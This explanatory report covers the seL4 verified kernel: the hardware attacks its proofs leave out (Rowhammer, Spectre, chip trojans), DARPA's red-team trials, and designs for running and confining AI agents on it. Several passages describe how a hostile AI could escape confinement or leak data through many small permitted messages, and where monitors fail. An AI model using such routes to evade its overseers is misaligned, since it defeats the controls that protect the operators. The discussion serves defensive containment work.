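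In a security mailing list discussion of Linux flaws, Alan Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle wrote that formal proofs did not protect anyone from Spectre and Meltdown because real processors did not behave as people's models assumed. These two 2018 attacks leak secrets through work a processor does in advance and then discards. seL4 9.0.0 (2018) introduced countermeasures to both attacks for x86, which seL4's release table lists as unverified at the time.

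One reply is to prove the processor correct as well. In 2019 a group that included Kumar, who built the verified box for a toy AI, extended CakeML's compiler proof down to a small verified processor. In 2021 researchers at MIT published a proof that extended from a program controlling a light bulb down to the RISC-V processor running it. Both processors were much simpler than the chips in phones or servers. These proofs concern the design, so they do not cover manufacturing defects. They also normally assume that memory returns whatever the processor last stored in it, which is not always true.

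### Rowhammer

A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory chip refreshes every row many times a second. Reading a row slightly disturbs the rows next to it. If a program reads the same rows often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. A program can therefore change memory it has no right to touch by reading its own.

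Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel described the Rowhammer effect in 2014, after inducing errors in 110 of 129 memory modules. A year later, researchers at Google used it to take control of a Linux machine by flipping bits in its page tables.

seL4 keeps its memory tables and capability tables in the same kind of chip. One flipped bit could turn a read-only page into a writable one, or make an entry point to somebody else's memory. The hardware would then enforce the corrupted entry as if someone had granted that access. The proofs do not help here, because they assume that memory keeps what the kernel puts in it. Heiser includes Rowhammer among the conditions under which "all bets are off".

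Manufacturers responded with chips that detect heavily read rows and refresh their neighbours early, but this has not been enough. In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published Phoenix, an attack on DDR5, the current generation of memory. It worked on all 15 modules they tested, which came from one large manufacturer, and gave them full control of an ordinary desktop computer in under two minutes. Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped the attack but slowed the machine by about 8%.

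The same year, a group at the University of Toronto flipped bits in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. A single flip in a stored model cut its accuracy at recognising images from about 80% to less than 1%. In 2026 the Toronto group and others flipped bits in a GPU's memory to take control of the computer it was attached to. The attack relied partly on the GPU's driver, which runs in kernel mode on Linux. On seL4, an attacker who corrupted the driver would gain only the driver's access, provided the rest of the memory stayed intact.

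Error-correcting memory, which is standard in servers, stores extra bits alongside the data, usually enough to repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two. This makes Rowhammer attacks much harder, and many attempts end in a crash rather than a takeover. But three or more flips in the right places can go undetected, and researchers have shown since 2019 that attackers can produce them. The Phoenix attack succeeded even though DDR5 chips correct some errors internally.

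seL4 gives designers one more option, because programs rather than the kernel decide how to use most of the memory. A supervisor could choose the assistant's frames so that unused rows separate them from everything else. The assistant's own memory tables would have to be on the far side of the gap too, since a flip there would give it access to memory for which it has no capability. To do this, the designer has to know which addresses lie in which rows. Manufacturers seldom publish this, and some flips occur more than one row away.

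### Tampering and back doors

The proofs also assume that nobody interferes with the machine physically. Heiser mentions radiation and overclocking (running a chip faster than its maker intended), either of which can make a processor skip an instruction or miscalculate, for example while the kernel is checking a capability. An operator can lock the server room to guard against physical interference, and the tamper-evident casings in Guillotine's design serve the same purpose.

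Software can cause some of this interference. Processors let programs adjust their speed and voltage to save power, and in 2017 researchers at Columbia University used these controls on a phone to cause errors that broke its security. If a chip exposes the controls as device registers, an seL4 designer can keep untrusted programs from using them by not giving those programs the frames that contain the registers. The risk then depends mostly on whether the designer knows the registers are dangerous.

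A manufacturer could also build in a fault deliberately. Peterson and colleagues worried about such trapdoors in 2017. Researchers at the University of Michigan had built one into a test chip in 2016 to show how little such an attack requires. Their tiny circuit gathers charge whenever a program performs an unusual operation. If the program repeats the operation often enough, the circuit switches it to the processor's privileged mode. Someone at the factory could add such a circuit after the designers had finished, so a proof about the design would not cover it, and ordinary tests would be very unlikely to trigger it.

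Open chip designs partly address this problem. Anyone can inspect an open design or try to prove it correct, and buyers do not have to rely on the manufacturer's word about what the chip is supposed to do. But flaws in a published design can still go unnoticed. T-Head published a version of the C910's design in 2021, and the CISPA researchers found GhostWrite three years later by running the same random instructions on different chips and comparing the results. Buyers also cannot easily check that a finished chip matches the published design. The reprogrammable chips that Peterson and colleagues considered would address this, but they are impractically slow.

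### CHERI

CHERI is a processor extension that the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International have developed since 2010. On an ordinary processor, a pointer, the value a program uses to find something in memory, is a number. CHERI replaces it with a hardware capability that also records which stretch of memory the program may reach through it and what it may do there. A hidden tag marks the capability as genuine. If a program tampers with the value, the processor clears the tag and blocks any memory access through that value. As with seL4's capabilities, a program can reduce a capability's rights but never add to them.

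seL4's capabilities control which objects a program can reach, but they do not prevent errors inside the program. Suppose the mail gateway has a bug that lets an overlong email overwrite the gateway's list of permitted addresses. The assistant could then email strangers, and seL4 would not prevent this, because the gateway is allowed to change its own memory. CHERI's capabilities, which control access to memory within a program, would normally stop the gateway when it tried to write past the end of the space for the email.

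CHERI could also help with the parts of the kernel that have no proof. In the x86 defect of July 2026, the kernel could jump to an address that a user program had made up. CHERI aims to prevent this kind of error, but no commercial x86 processor has it.

CHERI would not detect the mistake if the gateway's author had put the wrong address on the list, since the program would still be using its own memory correctly. It needs additional software to catch pointers to memory that has since been reused. The assumption that the hardware is sound also remains, because CHERI depends on the processor to handle the tags properly and on the memory to store them without errors.

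In July 2025 Hesham Almatary announced an experimental version of seL4 for CHERI processors on behalf of the CHERI Alliance, which promotes the technology. It came with a matching version of Microkit, on which Almatary had run a small example Rust program. The kernel is a modified copy of seL4, and the existing proofs do not carry over to modified code, so for now a designer who wants CHERI's protection inside programs has to give up the proofs about the kernel.

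## DARPA's trials of verified systems

Most of the software on any real seL4 machine is unverified, so the proofs alone don't show how well the machine would withstand skilled attackers. The best evidence comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. In one DARPA programme, professional hackers repeatedly attacked vehicles while engineers were rebuilding them on seL4. Two later programmes have tried to make the same methods usable by ordinary engineers and, most recently, by AI agents.

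### Rebuilding a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme ran from August 2012 to April 2017. According to DARPA's *HACMS* programme page, the plan was to start from a clean slate, with engineers writing formal specifications and tools generating both the code and a machine-checkable proof that the code met them. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company that later became part of Collins Aerospace, led the aircraft team, which also included Boeing, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and Heiser's group. The team had a budget of 18 million dollars, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. A separate team worked on a small robot and an army truck.

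The aircraft team developed its methods on a small quadcopter with open-source software, then tried them on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot.

The team replaced most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 of 100,000 lines according to DARPA's *HACMS* case study. Galois wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language it had designed for the purpose. Ivory has no null pointers, pointer arithmetic or arrays that change size, so programs written in it avoid the memory errors that attackers often exploit. The team proved that the quadcopter as a whole was free of such errors, that it would drop any message that was malformed or not properly authenticated, and that every valid message that reached it would eventually take effect. This first version ran on eChronos, a much smaller operating system from Heiser's group, and did not use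 seL4.

The Little Bird has two computers. The flight computer keeps it in the air, while the mission computer handles the link to the ground station and extras such as the camera. The original mission software was 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux. Boeing's engineers did not rewrite it all at once. They moved it onto seL4 in stages, which Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe in simplified form:

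1. The engineers put the whole mission program, with its copy of Linux, into a virtual machine on seL4. This added no security but made the next step possible.
2. They split the program between two virtual machines, one for the ground station link and one for camera-based navigation. A separate component controlled the network card that both needed.
3. They rewrote the critical parts to run directly on seL4, without Linux. These were communications, encryption and the mission manager, which directs the flight. The camera and WiFi software stayed in a Linux virtual machine.
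4. They worked out what an attacker could achieve by taking over each part. The network component, for example, was ordinary C code that might well have bugs. But an attacker who controlled it could only alter or add packets, and the encryption component would reject any that did not carry the right credentials.

John Launchbury, one of DARPA's managers for HACMS, called this a "seismic security retrofit", after the way engineers strengthen old buildings against earthquakes. The reasoning in the fourth step was informal, and nobody proved a theorem about the helicopter as a whole. seL4 was used to ensure that the components could affect one another only through the connections in the design.

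### Six weeks to break in

A "Red Team" from Draper Laboratory, the security firm Assured Information Security and Oxford University attacked the vehicles at the start of the programme and again after each 18-month phase. Under the rules described in *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the attackers had no physical access to the vehicles but had all the source code and design documents. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker can launch them against many vehicles at once.

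The Red Team connected to the original quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. The team compromised the original Little Bird within an hour through faults in third-party components (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*).

| Test | Protection | Attackers' access | Result |
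|---|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft, start of programme | Original software | Source code and documents, six weeks | Attackers could take control |
| Quadcopter, after phase 1 | Rewritten code on eChronos, without seL4 | Source code and documents, wireless attacks only, six weeks | No way in |
| Both aircraft, after phase 2 | seL4 on the mission computer | As above, plus full control of the Linux partition, six weeks | No way in from outside and no way out of the partition |
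| Little Bird in flight, February 2017 | seL4, with more rewritten components | Infected USB device and malicious camera software | Some subsystems compromised, flight unaffected |

The tests after phase 2 come closest to the problem of confining an AI. By then the quadcopter also had a mission computer running seL4, with critical code in one partition and a Linux virtual machine in the other. The Linux virtual machine ran a vision program and had direct access to the camera and WiFi hardware. The Red Team received administrator rights there, so, like an untrusted AI, it started inside the partition and could run any code. It could not get out of the partition or disrupt either vehicle's operation. In one test during flight, its attack destroyed the vision program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

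The 2017 flight took place in Arizona with a safety pilot on board (two test pilots, by DARPA's account). In one attack, a device in the USB socket that normally holds a data-logging drive carried a virus that tried to spread from the logging software to the rest of the mission computer. In the other, the camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed. At worst, the camera's virtual machine could send false data to the mission manager, which checks what it receives.

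### What the red-team results leave open

The team excluded several kinds of attack from the start. It assumed that the hardware worked, and it did not count jamming of the radio link, because nobody can prevent it. It also treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, including one to crash the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues acknowledge that they had no straightforward defence against an attacker who had taken over an authorised user's identity. The Little Bird's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof, and the team relied on the mission computer to keep attackers away from it.

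The proofs did not go as far as DARPA's claim that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck" in their partition. The quadcopter's mission computer ran Linux in a virtual machine on a 32-bit Arm chip. In 2018, seL4's proof for that kind of build covered functional correctness but not the integrity and confidentiality theorems, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. The Little Bird's original mission computer had an x86 processor, a type the article does not list among those with a current proof. If Boeing kept that processor, the helicopter flew on an unproved build of seL4.

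Participants also disagreed about whether vulnerabilities remained. McKenna (2017), in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, quotes Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins as saying that the team had proofs that its systems contained no exploitable vulnerabilities. The Red Team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), published a month later, praises the vehicles' security but states that vulnerabilities remained.

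Some of the weaknesses were in the specifications. The Red Team made one aircraft violate its geofence, a boundary that the software should never let it cross. It also found a way to crash a ground vehicle into obstacles, because the designers had used a poor model of how quickly the vehicle could slow down. Other weaknesses were in communications, much of which DARPA had ruled out of scope. Draper Laboratory also warned that people without expert knowledge could misuse the verification tools and believe they had guarantees they lacked.

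These findings are compatible with a narrower version of Cofer's claim. Cofer and colleagues quote the Red Team as finding no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the formally verified components it assessed in the final phase. The proofs seem to have eliminated the errors they covered, so the attackers had to look for mistakes in the software's requirements.

In arguing for hardening the world's computers, Peterson and colleagues wrote for the Foresight Institute that seL4 had withstood a red-team attack that no other known software had withstood. If remote attacks count, the first rebuilt quadcopter is a counterexample, since it survived six weeks of them without seL4. The claim is more plausible for the harder test, in which the attackers already controlled part of the machine. But HACMS did not put another well-designed kernel through that test, so its results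 cannot show that only seL4 would have passed. They do show that a system built on seL4 can survive such an attack, which is evidence about the rest of the design as well as the kernel.

### CASE: adding guards to a design

According to Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*, HACMS impressed the US Congress enough that a defence act directed the Defense Department to study its methods. Those methods still needed specialists, but DARPA's next programme in this line, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), aimed to let ordinary systems engineers build protection into their designs from the start. A team led by Collins built BriefCASE, a set of tools for this purpose, which Cofer (2022) describes as a single environment for design, verification and code generation.

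An engineer first models the system in AADL, a language for describing architectures. The model lists the components, the connections between them and the processors they run on, but leaves out the components' code. Each component can have a contract, which consists of an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. A tool called AGREE, which the Collins team had already used in HACMS, then tries to prove that the whole system meets a requirement if every component satisfies its contract. When the proof fails, AGREE produces a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the system violates the requirement.

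The team tried the tools on a surveillance drone in a case study that it published in 2021. The drone's route planner was existing open-source software from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and the team assumed that it might contain malicious code. In simplified form, protecting such a drone goes like this:

1. The engineer requires that every route reaching the flight computer stay out of the no-fly zones. An untrusted planner guarantees nothing, so AGREE finds a counterexample.
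2. The engineer chooses a protective change from a menu, and BriefCASE alters the model. It can put a *filter* in front of the planner to discard malformed messages from the ground. It can also put a *monitor* behind the planner to check its routes and block bad ones. A filter judges each message separately, whereas a monitor can also take account of what has happened before.
3. The engineer writes a contract for the monitor. If *Z* is the set of forbidden places, a simple one would be: for every route *r* that the monitor lets through, and every waypoint *w* in *r*, *w* ∉ *Z*. AGREE can now try to prove the requirement from this contract alone, whatever the planner does.
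4. BriefCASE generates the monitor's code from the contract in CakeML, whose verified compiler Kumar also used for the toy AI box.
5. Another tool, HAMR, generates the code that connects the components and the settings that tell seL4 which connections to allow. Existing software that nobody wants to rewrite, such as the planner, can run in a virtual machine.

The contract in step 3 covers only waypoints, a flaw of the same kind as those the Red Team found in HACMS. Two waypoints can lie on opposite sides of a no-fly zone, so that the straight line between them passes through it. The drone would then enter the zone even though the monitor satisfied its contract. AGREE might catch this if the engineer's requirement described the whole path, but not if the requirement also mentioned only waypoints.

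CASE also began to address one of the attacks that HACMS had left out. According to *Briefcase Full of Proofs* (Cofer, 2021), the University of Kansas contributed formally verified attestation, which lets one computer give another evidence of what software it is running. A drone could use attestation to refuse commands from a ground station running altered software, even if the station has the right cryptographic keys. It would not help against an authorised operator who gives a harmful order.

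For existing aircraft, *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer, 2022) recommends the approach used on the Little Bird, in which engineers move old code into virtual machines and build new protective components around it. The Collins team also used BriefCASE on real avionics systems, which Cofer takes as evidence that the methods work on software of practical size.

### PROVERS and AI agents that write the contracts

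PROVERS, which started in 2024, aims to make formal methods routine for engineers who are not proof experts. Collins leads one of its projects, INSPECTA, which builds on seL4. The project also funds some of the kernel's proofs, including work that lets engineers move seL4 to new Arm boards without a proof expert.

The project's main test case is RapidEdge, Collins's software for groups of military drones that work together. Cofer told the 2025 seL4 Summit that the team had run it on seL4 in a simulation with real computer hardware, repeating a mission that several drones had flown at a US Army exercise the year before. RapidEdge ran unmodified in a virtual machine, as in the first stage of the Little Bird's conversion. seL4 controls everything that enters or leaves the virtual machine, but the software inside is as vulnerable as before. The team plans to divide RapidEdge into several virtual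 machines and rewrite selected critical parts in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors.

A firewall that Robbie VanVossen of the engineering firm DornerWorks built in Rust already shows what the finished parts might look like. It sits between a network driver and a virtual machine, so the virtual machine can use the network without direct access to the network hardware. HAMR can turn a contract in the model into a formal contract for Verus, a tool that tries to prove that the Rust code always satisfies it. HAMR can also turn the model's contract into a small program that tests the code's inputs and outputs while it runs. VanVossen used both testing and Verus on the firewall.

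Researchers have since added AI agents to this process. John Hatcliff of Kansas State University, which leads HAMR's development, describes the work in the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit programme. Agents write the system model, the contracts and the components' code, then run the tests and proofs and prepare the reports. They call HAMR's functions through a standard interface for connecting AI models to other software, and they follow a step-by-step workflow that the researchers wrote. At fixed points, people discuss the design, decide and check which properties the system should have, and audit the results. Hatcliff's team has experimented with agents on INSPECTA's open example systems.

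Verus checks the code whether a person or an AI wrote it, which limits the risk of using AI for this. An agent that makes a mistake in a proof gets an error message. The contracts are the weak point because they can omit conditions, much as Moon and Varshney's model left a field empty. INSPECTA has people check the properties, which is the right place to catch such gaps. But a missing condition is hard to spot in a long contract, and agents can write contracts much faster than people can review them.

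HAMR can also generate monitors for rules about the whole system and about time, such as that a drone must answer every command within two seconds or must not repeat a manoeuvre more than three times in a minute. Engineers can use a monitor even when they cannot prove that the component it checks is correct.

### Overruling a component that nobody can verify

The geofence on the HACMS aircraft was a monitor of this kind. It overrode the rest of the software if the aircraft was about to leave its permitted area. Fisher and colleagues explain that the Little Bird's version had a proof of functional correctness and that seL4 protected it from tampering. Malware from a dishonest maintenance worker or a compromised camera might corrupt other software on board, but it could not disable the geofence. Klein had described to Muehlhauser this arrangement of a simple, trusted component monitoring a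 complicated one.

DARPA applied the same idea to machine learning in another programme, Assured Autonomy. In 2020 Cofer and others published a demonstration in which a neural network used camera images to guide a taxiing aircraft. Engineers had no accepted way to certify such a network, so the team put it inside a structure that limited what it could do. Several independent monitors checked whether the aircraft was in a safe position. If it was not, a simple component switched control from the network to a backup that could stop the aircraft. The system stayed safe even when the network had defects.

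The containment results from HACMS carry over fairly well to a general-purpose AI. seL4 treats all code in a partition alike, and attackers with administrator rights, the source code and six weeks to work are a reasonable stand-in for a hostile AI. But an AI might work for longer than these human attackers and in many copies, and it could try the hardware attacks that DARPA's rules excluded.

Another difference is that the camera was dispensable, so the quadcopter could do without the vision program when the Red Team destroyed it. An AI's output is the reason for running it, so Alice cannot do without her assistant's emails. Her safety depends on the mail gateway, much as the helicopter's depended on the mission manager checking the camera's data.

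Monitors carry over less well to AI agents. A geofence compares a position with a map, and the position can come from instruments that the untrusted software cannot alter. Some limits on an AI agent are just as easy to check, such as a maximum payment, a list of permitted recipients or a ban on changing certain files. There is no comparably simple test for lies in an email or a hidden back door in the AI's code. The taxiing network had one job, and the engineers could define in advance what would count as doing it dangerously.

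An AI can also do harm through a series of actions that are each permitted. If the gateway lets the assistant send short messages to an outside address, the assistant could send a long confidential document there one paragraph at a time. A monitor that keeps a history, like those HAMR now generates, could limit the total text sent in a day. But someone would first have to think of that rule and choose a limit low enough to protect the document and high enough for Alice's ordinary mail.

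## Running an AI workload on seL4: drivers, accelerators and guest systems

Before an AI model or agent can run on seL4, someone has to supply the drivers, file system and network software that the kernel leaves out, either by running Linux in a virtual machine or by writing new components. How hard this is depends mainly on the hardware. An agent's tools need a processor, a disk and a network card, and people already run seL4 systems with all three. Large models are harder to support because they need graphics processors (GPUs), whose drivers are very large and partly secret.

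### Devices that write to memory

Drivers on seL4 are ordinary programs, so if an attacker takes over the network driver, the processor's memory tables still keep the driver's code away from the rest of the machine. But the tables do not restrict the network card, because most fast devices read and write main memory directly (direct memory access, or DMA). The driver gives the card an address, and the card writes the next packet there. A malicious driver could give it the address of the kernel's data, and a packet from the internet would then overwrite that data.

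The usual defence is an IOMMU, a hardware unit between devices and memory. It uses the device number in each request to find that device's tables, translates the address, and blocks the request if the tables have no entry for it. On x86, an seL4 program can add a page to a device's tables only if it holds capabilities to both the page and the device's address space. If Alice's supervisor adds only the packet buffers, a hijacked network driver can garble or misdirect packets but cannot reach the kernel or the folder.

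The proofs do not cover any of this, since they assume that devices behave correctly. According to an older copy of seL4's list of caveats, the x86-64 proof applies to a kernel built without support for VT-d, Intel's IOMMU. The developers had tested that support on only two chipsets, both from before 2010, and warned that on others seL4 might disable the IOMMU or hang at startup. In November 2023 a participant on the seL4 mailing list complained that the x86 version lacked interrupt remapping, the IOMMU feature that stops a device from forging another's interrupts. Chubb (2023), a member of Heiser's group, asked for reviewers for a proposed fix in reply. According to the seL4 Foundation's summit programme, the group was still working on a clean model for IOMMU support in 2026.

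Some boards have no IOMMU, so an operator must trust every DMA device's driver as much as the kernel.

### Linux as a guest

Most AI software is written for Linux, so the quickest way to run it on seL4 is inside a Linux guest. The processor gives the guest a second layer of memory tables, which seL4 controls, so the Linux kernel can manage its own memory as usual but cannot reach anything outside its allotment. When it tries something it may not do directly, such as using a device it has not been given, the processor stops it and seL4 reports the event to a virtual-machine monitor, a program that imitates the missing hardware.

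On many systems all guests share one virtual machine monitor, so a guest that compromises it can reach the others. On seL4 each guest has its own monitor, which runs as an ordinary user-mode program. Trustworthy Systems points out that a compromised monitor therefore cannot break the isolation between guests. This isolation depends on the kernel's virtualisation code, which has a full set of security proofs on 64-bit Arm but none on x86. Until July 2026, a guest and its monitor on x86 could take over the kernel.

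Alice could run an unmodified off-the-shelf agent in such a guest. The guest confines Linux but leaves its flaws in place, so if a malicious document leads the agent to exploit one, the agent gains access to everything in the guest, including any passwords Alice stored there. She would do better to keep the passwords in the mail gateway and to use separate guests for jobs that should not mix, such as browsing the web and reading her contracts.

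A guest can also supply a missing driver. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a minimal Linux system containing one driver and a small program that passes requests between the driver and the rest of the machine. Supporting a new class of device this way takes a few weeks. The disk version needs 12 megabytes of memory while running, and an unoptimised graphics version needs 128. Heiser advises against using such drivers for safety-critical devices, because they depend on so much code, but says an IOMMU keeps the guest from compromising anything else. The group ran its driver guests on an Arm board, the Odroid-C4, for which the seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists no IOMMU. On that board, an attacker who controlled the guest could use the device to overwrite the kernel.

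### Native components on LionsOS

LionsOS, which Heiser's group builds on Microkit, replaces Linux's drivers and services with small programs that each do one job. If Alice's gateway ran on it, an email would leave the machine like this:

1. The gateway uses its own copy of a networking library to put the email's packets in a memory region set aside for it.
2. A program called a virtualiser, which shares the card among several clients, decides whose packet goes next. It converts the packet's position in the region into an address that the card can use.
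3. The driver gives this address to the card. The driver has no access to the packets themselves.
4. The card fetches the packet by DMA and sends it.

The drivers are short because they do little. Heiser and colleagues count between 397 and 668 lines in the drivers for three network cards, against 3,019 to 10,678 in the Linux drivers. A second-year student wrote the first driver less than 18 months after writing her first program. A payment terminal built on LionsOS has about 3,100 lines of trusted code and 66,000 lines of library code, which the group counts as untrusted because it runs inside a client and cannot break the isolation between components.

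Alice should not take too much comfort from that last number, because the networking library would run inside her gateway. An attacker who exploited a bug in the library could change the gateway's rule about who may receive mail. She could avoid this by having one program check the emails and another, which contains the library, send them. The second program could still misdirect an email unless the first had encrypted it.

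Trustworthy Systems hopes to prove the components of LionsOS correct one at a time, and Heiser expects the verification to finish in 2027. The group's *PISTIs-V* describes the project, which also aims to prove that the whole system enforces its security policies.

LionsOS is meant for embedded systems, such as cars and medical devices, whose components are known in advance. Its designers do not yet aim at cloud servers, let alone laptops. The only Python it runs is MicroPython, a cut-down version that cannot run most agent software. For now, a sensible design would run the agent in a Linux guest and the gateway and network driver as native components.

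### The cost of passing messages

Every packet on LionsOS passes through several programs, and each handover takes processor time. Critics of microkernels have long expected this to make such systems slow. Heiser and colleagues measured the effect with a program that returns every network packet it receives. On one core of an Arm board with a one-gigabit-per-second card, Linux peaked at about half of the card's capacity, while LionsOS reached the full rate with a third of the processor idle. On one core of an Intel server with a 10-gigabit card, Linux peaked at 4 gigabits per second, while LionsOS kept up with the card.

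The group tested its own system on a task that suits it, and Linux does much that LionsOS does not. Linux was also faster when a program opened more than five small files, because it caches file locations. But the result is evidence against the old objection that microkernels are too slow, at least for networking. LionsOS still handled the full load when the group added delays to imitate slower microkernels.

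According to the seL4 Foundation's *Performance*, seL4 is between two and ten times as fast as any other microkernel on key benchmarks. Heiser and colleagues cite measurements that Zeyu Mi and others published in 2019. A message and its reply took 986 processor cycles on seL4, 2,717 on Fiasco.OC and 8,157 on Google's Zircon. Fiasco.OC has since become L4Re, and L4Re's *Performance Overview* gives newer figures. The two projects test different processors, but some are close relatives:

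| Processor type | seL4, cycles per message | L4Re, cycles per message |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit Arm | 419 (Cortex-A57) | 702 (Cortex-A72) |
| 64-bit Intel | 741 (Core i7-6700) | 1,172 (Xeon Gold 6248R) |

On these figures, seL4 is about 1.6 times as fast as L4Re, a clear lead but smaller than the Foundation claims. The difference hardly matters for an AI agent, because even a thousand messages take well under a millisecond on these chips, far less time than a language model needs to write a sentence.

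### Several cores

A server has dozens of processor cores, but seL4's proofs cover only one. In seL4's existing multicore design, all cores share one copy of the kernel, and a single lock makes them take turns using it. The developers expected the lock to add little overhead because the kernel's operations are so short. Guangtao Zhu of Heiser's group found that this shortness makes the overhead more noticeable. The design can add around 50% overhead to critical operations, according to the summit programme.

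According to seL4's list of caveats, combining multiple cores, time budgets and virtual machines works only on 64-bit Arm and has had less testing. An agent in a Linux guest on a multicore Microkit system would need that combination. The developers also do not expect the shared kernel to prevent information from leaking between partitions.

The alternative is the multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4 with its own share of the memory. It needs no lock, so each core is as fast as a single-core system, and Zhu found that it scales better. The single-core proofs are also a natural starting point for verifying it, though that work is unfinished.

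The drawback is that each kernel keeps its own capability derivation tree, and none covers the whole machine. If the assistant ran on a different core from Alice's supervisor, a single Revoke call would not remove its access to a shared folder. The supervisor would have to rely on a program on the assistant's core to revoke that access there. Moving a running program between cores also becomes harder.

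Riverside Research, a non-profit that works on US national security, has a prototype of a third design, in which one core runs the only copy of the kernel and the other cores forward their system calls to it. Programs on those other cores do not have the kernel in their page tables.

### Graphics processors and other accelerators

AMD's graphics driver for Linux has more than five million lines, though most of them are machine-generated descriptions of the hardware. Nobody is going to replace it with a few hundred lines, as the LionsOS group did with network card drivers. NVIDIA, the main supplier of GPUs for AI, published the source code for the kernel part of its driver in 2022. But much of the driver's work happens in firmware on a small processor inside the GPU, and NVIDIA releases that firmware only in compiled form, so outsiders cannot verify it.

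An operator can avoid trusting the GPU's driver and firmware by giving the whole GPU to one Linux guest, with the driver inside the guest and the IOMMU limiting the GPU to the guest's memory. Faults in the driver or firmware then can't endanger the rest of the machine, provided the IOMMU works. The operator must also turn off a feature that lets a device translate addresses in advance and mark its requests as already checked. LionsOS had GPU support of roughly this kind in 2025, but only for drawing a payment terminal's screen, a much simpler task than running a language model.

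An IOMMU does not control access to a GPU's own memory. The GPU's driver and firmware manage the page tables for that memory, and seL4's capabilities do not apply there. If two guests share a GPU, only unproved code keeps their data apart, so each GPU should have one guest at a time.

Links between GPUs create another problem. A large model needs several GPUs, often spread over several machines. NVIDIA's NVLink lets one GPU read and write another's memory without going through the IOMMU, so two guests with linked GPUs are separate only if someone has configured the links to keep them apart. Network cards can also write directly into another machine's memory. That machine's IOMMU can limit which memory the card reaches, but the seL4 proofs cover a single machine, not a cluster.

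For small devices, Google designed the hardware as well. In October 2022 it announced KataOS, an operating system on seL4 for devices that run machine learning on private data, such as images of people or recordings of their voices. Google wrote it almost entirely in Rust. A companion project, Sparrow, was to combine KataOS with an open RISC-V chip design and OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip that checks the software a machine starts with. The first release ran on a simulated Arm processor. Google had changed the kernel to let it reclaim the memory used by the first program, and the proofs do not automatically cover a changed kernel.

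In 2023 Google released more of the work, including chip designs, as Open Se Cura and renamed the operating system CantripOS. The project's copy of seL4 still has notes that describe the RISC-V proofs as unfinished, though they were completed years ago. The idea still suits devices such as doorbells and hearing aids, where the model is small enough for a simple accelerator whose design anyone can inspect, but it does not extend to models that need a rack of GPUs.

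### Running the model or running its tools

An inference server is an ordinary program that computes text from a model's weights and the input, and the text does nothing until other software acts on it. An operator can therefore leave the model on a Linux machine with GPUs and use seL4 to run the software that acts on the text. The GPU machine would have one network cable, connected to an seL4 machine that runs the agent's tools, holds the passwords and has the only connection to the internet.

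This arrangement is practical now because it needs only network drivers, Linux guests and a gateway, all of which already exist. Many people already have half of it, since their agents call a model in its vendor's data centre. Running a small model on the processor alone, as Alice does, is also feasible, but running a large model's weights on seL4 is a research project.

The split leaves the GPU machine running unverified software. A crafted input could exploit a flaw in the inference server to take over that machine, and seL4 would not protect the weights from theft. The split also fails for an agent whose job is AI research, because the agent runs code it wrote on the unverified machine, and the single cable is then the main thing containing the agent.

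*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes a similar division for the agent itself. Before an agent starts, it must submit a list of the sites, files and tools it needs, and the system generates an interface with only those functions. If the list does not mention the network, the agent's environment has no network functions. A gateway holds the passwords, speaks the network protocols and pads outgoing messages to a standard size so that their length reveals less. The paper cites seL4 as evidence that a small kernel can be formally verified, but does not build on it. The design assumes that its own small kernel is trustworthy, and seL4 would be an obvious candidate for that kernel.

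Agents also start and stop tools constantly, which fits badly with Microkit's fixed set of components. Trustworthy Systems' *Carrels* project could help, though it targets small web services. A Carrels system starts with a fixed number of empty containers, loads a program into one when needed, and empties the container when the program ends. Each program comes with a list of signed permissions for the outside services it may use, so an operator could start the same tool with different access for each task. Programs that need more than the built-in library offers can run in a stripped-down Linux guest.

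The project began in April 2025 with funding from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and aims to be at least as fast as Linux containers. The summit programme reports low overheads in preliminary tests.

### Verified isolation in the cloud

Most companies rent their servers, so they may not be able to run their own seL4 machine. Neutrality, a Swiss company with Heiser as its chief scientific officer, is building Atoll to run customers' virtual machines on seL4. Atoll uses a multikernel on ordinary x86 servers. Neutrality's *seL4 on Big Iron* (2025) describes network cards that each appear as several virtual cards, with a separate IOMMU number for each virtual card, so that every customer can drive one directly. The company's engineers acknowledge that keeping customers apart then depends on the card, the IOMMU and the firmware as well as seL4.

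The seL4 Foundation describes Atoll as providing a mathematical proof of isolation between customers. This is best read as the goal, because seL4's proofs don't cover virtual machines on x86 or running the kernel on more than one core. In September 2025, Neutrality planned to have a working demonstrator by the end of that year and industrial pilots in 2026. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, also lists a prototype proposed for trials with early customers in 2026.

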